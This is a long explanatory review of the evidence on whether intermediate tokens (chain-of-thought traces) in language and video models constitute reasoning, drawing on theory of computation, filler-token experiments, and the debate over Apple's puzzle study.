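# Is It Reasoning? The Evidence on Intermediate Steps in Language and Video Models

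## What intermediate steps are, and what calling them reasoning claims

Intermediate tokens are the text that a language model generates between a question and its final answer. Researchers usually call this text a chain of thought when it reads like worked steps. "Trace" is a more neutral name because it implies nothing about what the text does. On many problems in mathematics, logic and programming, language models answer more accurately when they generate a trace first, and companies now train them to generate long traces and sell the result as "reasoning models". Some video generators can similarly solve a maze by generating a video in which a dot travels to the exit. The common explanation in both cases is that the system reasons, and that it does so in the steps a viewer can see. That explanation combines several claims, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

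### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. One run of this computation is called a forward pass. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and send these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list with information from earlier tokens. The software then picks one token, either the most likely or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs another pass on the longer text, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes.

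So a model that answers immediately has only one pass between the end of the question and the first token of its answer, and that pass has as many layers for 2 + 2 as for a page of algebra. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) thought this limit was part of the reason models of the time failed at long addition. Their remedy was to train models to write out their working in a "scratchpad". To teach a model 29 + 57, they gave it training text that spelled out the schoolbook method: 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1; then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8; the answer is 86. Once the model has written "carry 1", that text is part of the input to every later pass and available to attention, so no single pass has to handle more than one column.

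The remedy worked for addition. Nye and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) on sums of one to eight digits. Even the largest failed without a scratchpad, while models above a certain size succeeded with one. On sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, models without scratchpads failed completely, while those with them improved steadily with size. But steps lowered accuracy when the team had only 374 programming tasks to train on. Models that traced a program line by line predicted its output correctly 5% of the time, compared with 10% for models that predicted it directly.

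The only new information one pass gives the next is the token it picked. (Software also stores the numbers from earlier positions to save time, but it could recompute them from the text.) Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Position*, which urges researchers to stop treating traces as thoughts. They argue that a person who says "aha" may be signalling a sudden change of mind, whereas a model's next pass differs from the last only in having "aha" in its context. They are right about what carries over between passes, but that leaves open how much a pass can compute from the text already there, and so what the added word does.

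### From worked examples to reasoning models

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write intermediate steps without any training. They put eight word problems with worked solutions before each new question. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved problems gave only answers. When they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. On single-step problems, it left accuracy almost unchanged or slightly lowered it. Another 2022 paper showed that simply asking a model to think step by step could have a similar effect. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison described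 o1, the first prominent reasoning model, as a specialised extension of that trick.

That model was o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, according to its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). In this kind of training, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. On AIME 2024, an exam for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 12%.

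The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For an experimental model, R1-Zero, it started from a base language model and sampled 16 outputs for each question, each consisting of a trace and an answer. A rule-based checker gave one reward for a correct answer and another, of equal weight, for putting the trace between the prescribed markers. Nothing scored the steps themselves. The training program then computed for each output an "advantage":

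advantage = (reward of this output − mean reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training made outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 outputs follow the format, 4 of them reach the right answer, and a right answer earns 1 point, those 4 each get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other 12 each get about −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole output, so when a trace reaches the right answer, training reinforces its false steps as much as its true ones. With this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens.

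R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples in a conversational style and later added a reward for the share of words in the target language. That reward lowered accuracy slightly, but the company kept it because people prefer readable text. R1's traces may therefore seem clear and human partly because DeepSeek trained the model to write readably.

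OpenAI hides o1's raw trace from users and shows them a summary written by a model. Quanta Magazine's essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic adopted the same policy. It also says that the "chain of thought" OpenAI released for a much-noticed mathematical proof in 2026 was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Experimental findings about traces do not automatically hold for such summaries.

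### How a video diffusion model produces a video

A video is a sequence of still images, or frames, but a typical video diffusion model does not draw them one after another. It starts with random noise in the place of all of them. In each denoising step the network takes in the whole noisy video, together with the user's text and often a starting image, and turns it into a slightly less noisy version. After some dozens of steps a clean video remains. (For economy, most systems work on a compressed version and expand it into images at the end.)

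Within each denoising step, attention runs across all frames in both directions, so a patch of frame 40 can influence frame 5 as easily as the reverse. In a language model, token 40 is generated after token 5 and cannot change it. A generated video of a maze solution therefore has two orders, the order in which the frames play and the order in which the network removes noise. The solution could take shape from frame to frame, as the chain-of-frames hypothesis holds, or from one denoising step to the next, as the chain-of-steps hypothesis holds.

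At each denoising step, the network predicts the finished video, and this prediction is called the clean-video estimate. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) uses the estimate to observe what happens across denoising steps, but stresses that it is not a stage of the generation itself, since the next step starts from the video that is still noisy. Instead of denoising all frames together, some newer systems stream the video, producing frames in order, a stretch at a time, so that a user can start watching early. *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that joint denoising allows revision of the whole video but takes far more computation than streaming, which it finds poor at puzzles with many steps.

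### Five claims in one word

Given 29 + 57 again, a model trained only on sums and answers might drop the carry and give 76. A model trained on sums with written steps might produce "9 + 7 = 16, write 6, carry 1; 2 + 5 + 1 = 8" and give 86. Someone who says the second model reasoned its way to 86 may mean any of five things.

The most modest claim is *gain*, that steps raise accuracy. An experimenter can establish this with a few thousand sums, but not with a single pair of answers. Even then, the improvement may not come from the written steps. Training on worked sums may have made the model so good at addition that it would still answer 86 if the experimenter blanked out the steps before the answer. In that case gain holds, but *dependence*, the claim that the answer changes with the steps, is false.

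If blanking out the steps changes the answer back to 76, dependence is true. The experimenter can then put a row of dots where the steps stood. If the answer returns to 86, the model needed some tokens in that place but it did not matter which, so *content*, the claim that what the steps say affects the answer, is false. If the dots do not restore 86, and changing "carry 1" to "carry 0" turns the answer into 76, *content* is true.

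The words in the intermediate steps can affect the answer without amounting to a method. For example, the model may have learnt a layout for short sums and how to copy digits from it, but get the carry wrong when it has to add three numbers instead of two. In that case the *procedure* claim is false, because a valid method extends to unfamiliar cases. Nye and colleagues tested for this with nine- and ten-digit sums, which were out-of-distribution, meaning that they differed systematically from the problems in training.

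*Report* is the claim that the steps describe the computation the model used. Suppose a model carries correctly when adding numbers of any length. Its trace contains the words "counting on seven from nine gives sixteen", but the network produced 16 in a single pass from a stored association, without counting. The addition is sound and later steps use every written result, but the account of where 16 came from is false. This trace lacks what is usually called faithfulness.

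The five claims are not strictly ordered. Wei and colleagues found that their smaller models produced fluent but illogical chains of thought and scored lower than they did without them. The models' answers apparently depended on the steps but were worse as a result.

Faithfulness is also easy to confuse with trace validity, which means that the steps are correct and lead to the answer given. Wei and colleagues checked by hand 50 traces in which Google's LaMDA model had reached the right answer. They found that 48 were valid and the other two had reached the answer by coincidence. Of 50 traces with wrong answers, 46% were almost correct and the rest contained major errors. Valid steps tended to accompany right answers, but a valid derivation that the model composed to suit an answer would have passed the same check. The paper leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'". OpenAI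 presented the hidden trace as a way to read the model's mind on the assumption that the trace is faithful, which is the point in question.

Much of the current disagreement comes from people defending different claims on this list. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, summarized the evidence for Quanta Magazine by saying that the steps improve results, that the text need not be faithful to what goes on inside the model, and that one can remove a lot of it. She accepts gain, doubts report, and denies dependence for much of the text. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI asserted all five claims when he told the same magazine that the model reasons as a human would.

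### Rival explanations

If the steps raise accuracy, the word "reasoning" suggests that they do so by letting the model compute in stages in the text. Under this explanation, each pass does a small piece of work and writes down the result for later passes to build on, as with the carry. A test by Wei and colleagues gives it some support. When they prompted models to write only the equation before the answer, accuracy hardly improved on GSM8K, though it did improve on problems of one or two steps. For the harder problems, the sentences between question and equation seem to have helped.

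Intermediate steps might also help by giving the model extra computation, regardless of what the words mean. The model processes each additional token through all its layers, and later positions can use the results. Wei and colleagues also tested this possibility, with prompts that led the model to write a row of dots before answering, and accuracy stayed near the level without steps. The test was weak because the number of dots matched the number of characters in the equation, far fewer than in a chain of full sentences, and nobody had trained these models to use dots. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, cites later experiments in which models solved complex tasks with filler in place of steps, or improved when they could generate a special "pause" token.

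The trace might also help retrieval, because the added words could make the model more likely to reproduce something close to a solution from its training data. Kambhampati favours a version of this explanation. Another test in the 2022 paper placed the worked steps after the answer in the examples. The models saw the same instructive text but did no better than with plain examples, so seeing worked solutions was not enough. But the models' own steps also came after their answers, too late to prompt any retrieval, so the test does not rule out this explanation.

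The same test bears on post-hoc rationalisation, in which the trace justifies an answer the model had already reached. If the models of 2022 had generally reached their GSM8K answers before writing the steps, moving the steps after the answer would have preserved the accuracy gain, but the move eliminated it. Rationalisation remains possible on easy questions, where steps bring no gain, and in models trained quite differently.

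Finally, a correct answer may be due to another component of the system. OpenAI reports that o1 scored 74% on AIME, 83% when the company took the majority answer of 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. In the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 with further training scored 213 points using a strategy to select which programs to submit, and would have scored 156 with random selection. The model and its traces were the same in each comparison. Other systems pair a model with software that checks proofs. A video generator may receive its instructions from a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands the user's request and could solve the puzzle while doing so.

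These explanations lead to different expectations about what an experimenter will see:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Stepwise computation in the text | A wrong intermediate result carries through to the answer; filler in place of the steps destroys the gain |
| Extra computation | Filler of the same length preserves the gain, at least after suitable training |
| Retrieval helped by added context | False steps do little harm as long as they resemble the kind of text that accompanies a right answer |
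| Justification of an answer already fixed | Deleting or changing the steps leaves the answer as it was; one can read the answer from the model's activations before the steps begin |
| Another component | The gain shrinks or vanishes when the experimenter removes that component |

Real results will be less clear-cut than the table. A model that corrects a planted error gives the same final answer as one that ignores the steps. The explanation may also vary between problems, since the same model might work out a ten-digit sum in the text but rationalise its answer to 2 + 2.

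### "Emergent" is not a mechanism

Papers on these models often describe reasoning as "emergent", in two senses that have little to do with each other.

In *DeepSeek-R1* the word means that nobody explicitly taught the behaviour. During training, R1-Zero's traces began to include checks, second attempts and a growing number of "waits", one of which introduces an "aha moment". The word describes what the reward left out, but it needs qualifying, because training rewarded the presence of a trace and the prompt included an instruction to go through a reasoning process first. Any of the explanations above could apply to a behaviour that nobody taught. A "wait" might start a real check, provide extra computation, or imitate the style of people who write out their working.

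Wei and colleagues call an ability "emergent" if it appears only in large models. Chain-of-thought prompting helped at around 100 billion parameters but not in small models. In this sense, emergence describes how accuracy changes with model size. Written steps can also help below that threshold, since Nye and colleagues had already improved models of a billion parameters or fewer by training them on the steps.

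A sudden jump can have an ordinary cause. R1-Zero's accuracy and the length of its traces both jumped at training step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an output. In other cases the cause is a change inside the model. *Opening the Black Box* reports on small models that seem only to memorise for a long time and then abruptly begin to combine facts correctly. The performance curve showed this change but not its cause, which researchers found by looking inside the network, where one circuit gradually replaced another.

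### McDermott's warning

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained about a habit among his colleagues that he called the "wishful mnemonic". A programmer would name a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, and readers, especially the programmer, would then believe that it understood. McDermott wrote that such a programmer is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He advised naming the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

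In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) extended the complaint to tests. Researchers name a benchmark after the skill they hope it measures, such as reading comprehension or language understanding. When a program beats the human score, sometimes through statistical shortcuts in the data, the press reports that machines read better than people. Mitchell argued that such words mislead the public and can also unconsciously shape how experts see their own systems, even if the experts mean them only as shorthand.

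The markers around R1-Zero's trace contain the word "think", which makes them a close modern counterpart of UNDERSTAND. McDermott allows that a wishful name may turn out to be accurate. But if DeepSeek had labelled its markers G0034, the score on AIME would still have been 77.9%, and the name would have given nobody a reason to believe anything beyond the gain.

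## Theory: what extra steps allow a model to compute

The theory of computation offers one explanation for why intermediate steps improve accuracy. Theorists treat a transformer as a machine with a fixed number of layers and work out which problems it can solve in one pass, and which additional problems it can solve if it can write tokens and read them back. Their results are about what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters, but training may never find that setting.

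### Tracking five objects

Place five objects, A to E, in positions 1 to 5, carry out a list of swaps, and write down the arrangement after each one:

| Swap positions | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

At each step, a model that writes out this table only has to look up the latest arrangement and the next swap, then exchange two letters, which takes no more work for the four-thousandth swap than for the fourth.

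A model that has to answer at once must get from the list of swaps to E C D A B within its layers. Each layer works on every part of the list at the same time, so it can merge neighbouring swaps instead of carrying out one swap per layer. The first two swaps together move A to position 3 and shift B and C one place to the left. The last two together exchange the letters in positions 1 and 5 and those in positions 3 and 4. A second round merges these two results and gives E C D A B. Two rounds of merging handle four swaps, three handle eight, and ten handle 1,024. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the model can carry out.

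Some problems have a shortcut that needs the same number of layers however long the input is. One example is adding up a list of numbers and giving the remainder after division by 7. Because the order of the numbers is irrelevant, a model can count how often each one occurs and work out the remainder from the counts. The order of swaps does matter, since doing "2 and 3" before "1 and 2" gives C A B D E instead of B C A D E. Mathematicians know cleverer shortcuts for swapping up to four objects, but nobody has found one for five, and most theorists believe none exists.

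Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on both kinds of task. For rearrangements of five objects, models without steps mostly stayed around 20% accuracy, the same as guessing one of five numbers. Models that wrote the running arrangement solved the task. To test whether the steps helped simply by giving models more to learn from, the team also trained models to predict the running arrangement at each position of the input, without letting them write it down and read it back. These models had the same information in training but still did not solve the task. For remainders after division by 7, the same kind of training was enough for shallow models at moderate lengths, as the theory predicts.

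Reading back its own output lets a model compute more because a result that has reached the top layer can start again at the bottom. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the result's depth to zero. The model can then carry out a chain of operations, each depending on the one before, whose length is limited only by the length of the trace.

### How much each number of steps adds

To describe how much extra steps add to what a model can compute, theorists sort problems into classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with input length. Five classes are relevant here. In the first two, the number of gates in a circuit can grow only polynomially, which means no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube.

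| Class | What can solve the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | A circuit with the same number of layers for every input length, whose gates include majority votes over many inputs | Remainder of a long sum after division by 7 |
| NC¹ | A circuit of two-input gates whose layers may increase with the logarithm of the input length | Tracking rearrangements of five objects |
| L | A computer whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input length | Following a chain of pointers to its end |
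| NL | The same computer, if it always guessed right when several paths were open | Deciding whether one-way links lead from one point to another |
| P | An ordinary computer, in a polynomial amount of time | Working out what follows from a set of if–then rules |

Each class contains the ones above it. Theorists believe that all five differ, but nobody has proved even that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

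William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided the precision of its internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as nearly everyone assumes, no such model can track five objects through lists of every length. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves, under the same assumption, that a model of fixed depth would have to grow faster than any polynomial to directly answer two kinds of school problem, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime number. If it writes out the usual working line by line, a model of constant size can do the arithmetic with five layers and solve the equations with four.

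A short trace adds very little. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that when the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a model can solve only problems in L, and they knew of no concrete problem where so few steps would help. For a simpler number format, Li and colleagues proved that such a model cannot even solve problems outside TC⁰. Their argument relies on the small number of possible traces. For example, an input of length 1,000 gets about ten steps, and if each step writes a 0 or a 1, ten steps allow only 1,024 different traces. A wide circuit can check all of these in parallel, without generating tokens one at a time, and keep the trace in which every token is what the model would have written.

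If the number of steps can grow in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can do any bookkeeping that needs a fixed number of states, including tracking the five objects. It can also do whatever a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, does in that many steps. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each written token records one change to the machine's memory. To read a memory cell, the transformer uses attention to find the latest token that changed it. With polynomially many steps, the model can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time (the class P). Li and colleagues reached a similar result by having each step compute one gate of a circuit, though they allow a different model for each input length.

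These constructions need favourable assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention divides its weight equally among the positions it selects and ignores the rest, and they changed how the network rescales its numbers between layers. The limits hold with or without these changes, so theorists are more certain about what models cannot do than about what they can.

Some of the separations no longer depend on conjecture. Li and colleagues showed that a model that stores each number in a constant number of bits cannot determine in one pass whether a long string contains an odd number of ones, but can with intermediate steps. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that once the number of steps is at least proportional to the input length n, any increase in the exponent lets a model solve more problems. For example, some problem is solvable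 with about n^1.01 steps but not with about n, so a model with slightly more than n steps can solve something that a model with none cannot. The proof is indirect and does not identify a natural problem of this kind, so the claim that one pass cannot track five objects still depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different.

The number of steps these proofs require may also be more realistic than it first seemed. A Turing machine is a slow stand-in for a real computer because it moves along its tape one cell at a time, and going through one can square the number of steps. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Yanhong Li, 2026) instead has the trace imitate a machine that can jump to any place in memory. For simple instruction sets, the trace is then longer than the original computation by only a logarithmic factor or the square of that factor.

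These theorems all concern inputs that grow without limit. Li and colleagues use theirs to explain why Wei and colleagues saw no benefit when models wrote a row of dots in place of steps. That explanation seems premature, since dots sometimes do help. Those models also may not have been short of depth, because a school mathematics problem takes only a few operations and a large model has dozens of layers.

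### Dots in place of steps

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, built a task where they expected dots to help. The model must decide whether any three short digit strings in a list sum to a multiple of ten in every digit position. For 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because 75, 22 and 13 give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. A single attention layer compares pairs easily, but as the list grows, the number of triples soon becomes too large for a small network.

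The team trained a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters from scratch on ten million examples. With lists of six strings of three digits, it could learn the task with or without dots. With twelve strings, the model with dots reached 100%. The one that answered immediately got 66%, close to chance, even after training five times as long. In a second task, the model had to count pairs that add up to zero, but the digits were disguised and the key to the disguise came only in the last input token. It scored 93.6% with filler, 95.1% with written steps and 78.7% with neither.

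In the first task, each dot can attend to two of the strings and store their sum. In the next layer, each dot can check whether a third string brings its sum to zero, and the answer position then checks whether any dot found one. To test whether the trained model used the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze everything below the final attention layer and retrained that layer to answer from fewer of them. It reached 98% accuracy with 60% of the dots. That is roughly the share this method would need, since each pair has to be added only once and the model had about twice as many dots as pairs.

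No dot depends on the result of an earlier pass, so software could attach all the dots to the question in advance and the model could process them in parallel. Dots therefore make the computation wider but no deeper, and a transformer with polynomially many dots is still limited to TC⁰. "Carry 1" is different, because the model must work it out before the next pass can begin. With more dots, a model could merge more pairs of swaps at once, but a long enough list would still need more rounds of merging than the model has layers. A word like "aha" may also help as a dot does, by giving the model one more position at which to compute, even if its meaning contributes nothing.

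The model learned to use dots only when Pfau and colleagues mixed the dotted examples with an equal number that wrote out all the pair sums in a fixed order, a method whose steps can be divided among the dots. With dotted examples alone, accuracy stayed around 71% on lists of fourteen strings, no better than without dots. When the written examples used a more natural method, in which each step depended on the results of earlier ones, nothing transferred to the dots in eight of nine training runs. People's written reasoning mostly has this step-by-step dependence. Pfau and colleagues concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, and earlier tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no effect.

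Results from larger models complicate this conclusion. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models with no known training on filler. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% with a hundred or more dots or counting numbers before the answer. On short chains of equations, it rose from 31% to 61%. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as expected if the extra positions have to process the question.

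This result need not contradict the theory. A chain of equations is serial, but these chains have only a few links, which fit within the layers of a large network. Brauer and colleagues also decoded the model's activations at each layer and position. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as when the model answered directly, but spread over more positions. With written working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. When they copied the stored activations at 100 dots from one chain of equations into another, the model gave the first chain's answer 6.4% of the time. When they did the same with additions like the Mozart question, the model gave the first question's answer 13% of the time. The dots therefore carried some of the computation, which seems to have been a single pass spread over more positions.

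Studies disagree about how general the effect is. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, with smaller models tending to gain more. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that, for one large Qwen model, every kind of filler helped with counting variables but none helped with arithmetic. In four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while the names of animals or fruits reduced it to almost zero. *Think Fast* (2026) tested recent frontier models across many benchmarks and found practically no effect overall, though repeating the question helped some of them moderately.

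The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Brauer and colleagues chose problems that break cleanly into a few parts, while *Think Fast* averaged results over a broad collection of them. So extra computation does have an effect, but it cannot account for most of the benefit of written steps. Even where filler helped the Qwen model, it did not match an ordinary chain of thought.

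### Facts that seldom appear together

Steps can also help with problems that a model has more than enough layers to solve in one pass. One example is the question of which river flows through the city where Brahms was born. Many texts say that Brahms was born in Hamburg, and many say that Hamburg lies on the Elbe, but few mention Brahms and the Elbe together. A model trained on such texts has good estimates of each link but a poor estimate of how Brahms relates to the Elbe. If it writes "Hamburg" first, each pass needs only a link that was common in training.

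Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) proposed that chains of thought work in this way. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes their theory as a path through something like a Bayes net, which is a diagram of the things that bear directly on one another. In the Brahms example, the calculation is

P(river | Brahms) = sum over cities of P(city | Brahms) × P(river | city)

The formula is valid if, once the city is known, Brahms gives no further information about the river. A model that samples a city and then a river draws from the distribution on the right-hand side, using only the two probabilities it can estimate well.

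This account and the theory of depth make different predictions. If depth is the bottleneck, steps should matter when a chain of operations is long, however familiar each link is. If the training data is the bottleneck, steps should matter even for two links when the ends rarely occur together, and should add little when they often do. Dots should also be less useful if the bottleneck is the data, because they do not put "Hamburg" into the context. But in tests by Brauer and colleagues, filler improved DeepSeek V3's score from 61% to 70% on questions with two links, such as the last letter of the capital of an Indian state. This suggests that the model can sometimes make the connection internally.

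A chain of reasoning can reach a wrong answer even when each step is familiar. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* cites evidence that models tend to follow one path greedily, often towards an existing bias, and struggle to explore alternatives. For example, someone who wrongly believes Brahms was born in Vienna, not Hamburg, will just as easily conclude that the river in his birthplace is the Danube.

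Later theory also considers the prompt. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided the error of a model prompted with worked examples into two parts. One comes from inferring the intended task from the examples, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The other comes from the pretrained model's imperfect estimates, and adding examples does not remove it.

Others accept that steps depend on patterns in training and draw a harsher conclusion. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues, on theoretical rather than experimental grounds, that asking for steps merely constrains a model to imitate the form of reasoning in its pretraining data. A study by Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University, reported in The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, offers experimental support. According to a summary by the blogger Sean Goedecke,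 the study's toy model performed noticeably worse as soon as the required chain was slightly longer than those in training, and it made many more errors when a meaningless token was added. Goedecke doubts that results from such a small-scale setup reveal much about reasoning models.

Feng and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to simplify arithmetic expressions with 1 to 15 operators, one operation at a time, and it still performed well on expressions with 16 to 18. The extension is modest, but it is the kind of evidence needed to show that a model has learned a procedure. Imitating a pattern and carrying out a method are also hard to tell apart when the pattern is "replace one operation by its result and copy the rest", because a model that imitates it without error on expressions of any length is doing arithmetic.

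### From possible to learned

Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their positive results do not imply that a transformer can learn to use steps effectively. In Pfau and colleagues' experiments, for example, the same small network solved the triples task perfectly after one course of training but failed after another. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that most of the literature has dealt with what transformers can express, and much less with what they can learn.

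Learning can succeed when training supplies the right steps. Feng and colleagues trained models on a million worked examples per task, and three layers were enough for nearly perfect accuracy, even on systems of five equations whose solutions ran to about 500 tokens. Models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60%, even with more layers. But the experimenters had chosen a correct method and written every step of it into the training data. R1-Zero, by contrast, was rewarded only for the final answer and the format, so nothing in its training required the trace to hold the running state of a computation.

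Turing machines accept or reject an input, whereas language models assign probabilities to strings. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) calls comparing the two directly a category error. Most of the theorems also assume that the model always writes its most likely token. Deployed models often sample instead, which can introduce errors, and one wrong arrangement in the middle of a list of swaps makes all the later ones wrong.

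Of the five claims, the theorems give a good reason to expect gain on long serial problems, and they show that dependence, content and procedure are possible. A fixed-depth model that solves such problems at lengths its layers alone can't handle must be storing information in its trace. The theorems do not require that information to be in the form a reader would expect, so they leave report open even for these problems. For a school problem that might fit into one pass, they also leave open whether the model uses the trace at all. Experimenters have to test that, for instance by training models on traces from other problems or by shuffling the words of a trace.

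## Final answers: what success and failure on hard problems show

A test of final answers can establish gain. It can also give evidence against procedure, if the model stops solving problems of the same kind as they get longer. It gives only indirect evidence on the other claims, because a model can reach a right answer by working through the steps, remembering a solution or guessing.

### Apple's four puzzles

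Mathematics benchmarks are imperfect evidence because the problems may be in a model's training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did worse on the 2025 AIME exam than on the 2024 one, while people did better, which may be a sign of this problem. The Apple team therefore used four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules.

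| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is present | 11 for three pairs |
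| Blocks world | Rearrange stacks of n blocks into a target pattern, moving only top blocks | Grows roughly in line with n |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves needed, from 31 with five disks to 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. The team sampled 25 solutions from each model at each size, and a simulator checked every move. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a trace, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini.

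On the smallest puzzles, the models without long traces did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Their traces grew longer as the puzzles got harder, then became shorter near the point of collapse, even though most were far below the limit of 64,000 tokens.

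The team then put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to execute it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, as it did with checker jumping. This result counts most against the view that the models carry out a procedure in the trace, because executing a given method should be much easier than finding one.

The number of moves a puzzle required also did not predict failure. Claude solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed the 11-move river crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river crossings are rare on the web and so were rare in the models' training data. That would fit an explanation based on retrieval.

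### What survived the replies

The quickest reply was Lawsen's (2025) *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that the model Claude Opus largely drafted. Its most damaging point was that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had scored models as failing river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. They have since dropped those sizes, but reply that the models had mostly failed at three pairs already.

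That failure seems specific to certain models. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle. It had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and with a boat for four it solved puzzles of up to 100 pairs. A 100-pair puzzle takes about 200 crossings, but the same few repeat because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over. Gemini struggled only with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

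Lawsen also argues that models failed the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long. Some outputs stopped partway with a remark that the pattern continues. But at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for up to twelve disks, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine. He suggests that they stop early because they misjudge their own limits. If that were the only problem, the moves listed before a model stops would still be correct, but Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves. The first one typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 moves with ten.

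Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position it had reached. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working on the puzzle in dialogue did worse. They struggled from four disks on and often moved disks back and forth without end.

The scoring is a subtler problem, because one wrong move fails the whole solution. A small, constant error rate per move can therefore look like a sudden collapse as the puzzles get longer. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve the five-disk puzzle in 73% of attempts, the eight-disk puzzle in 8% and the ten-disk puzzle in 0.003%.

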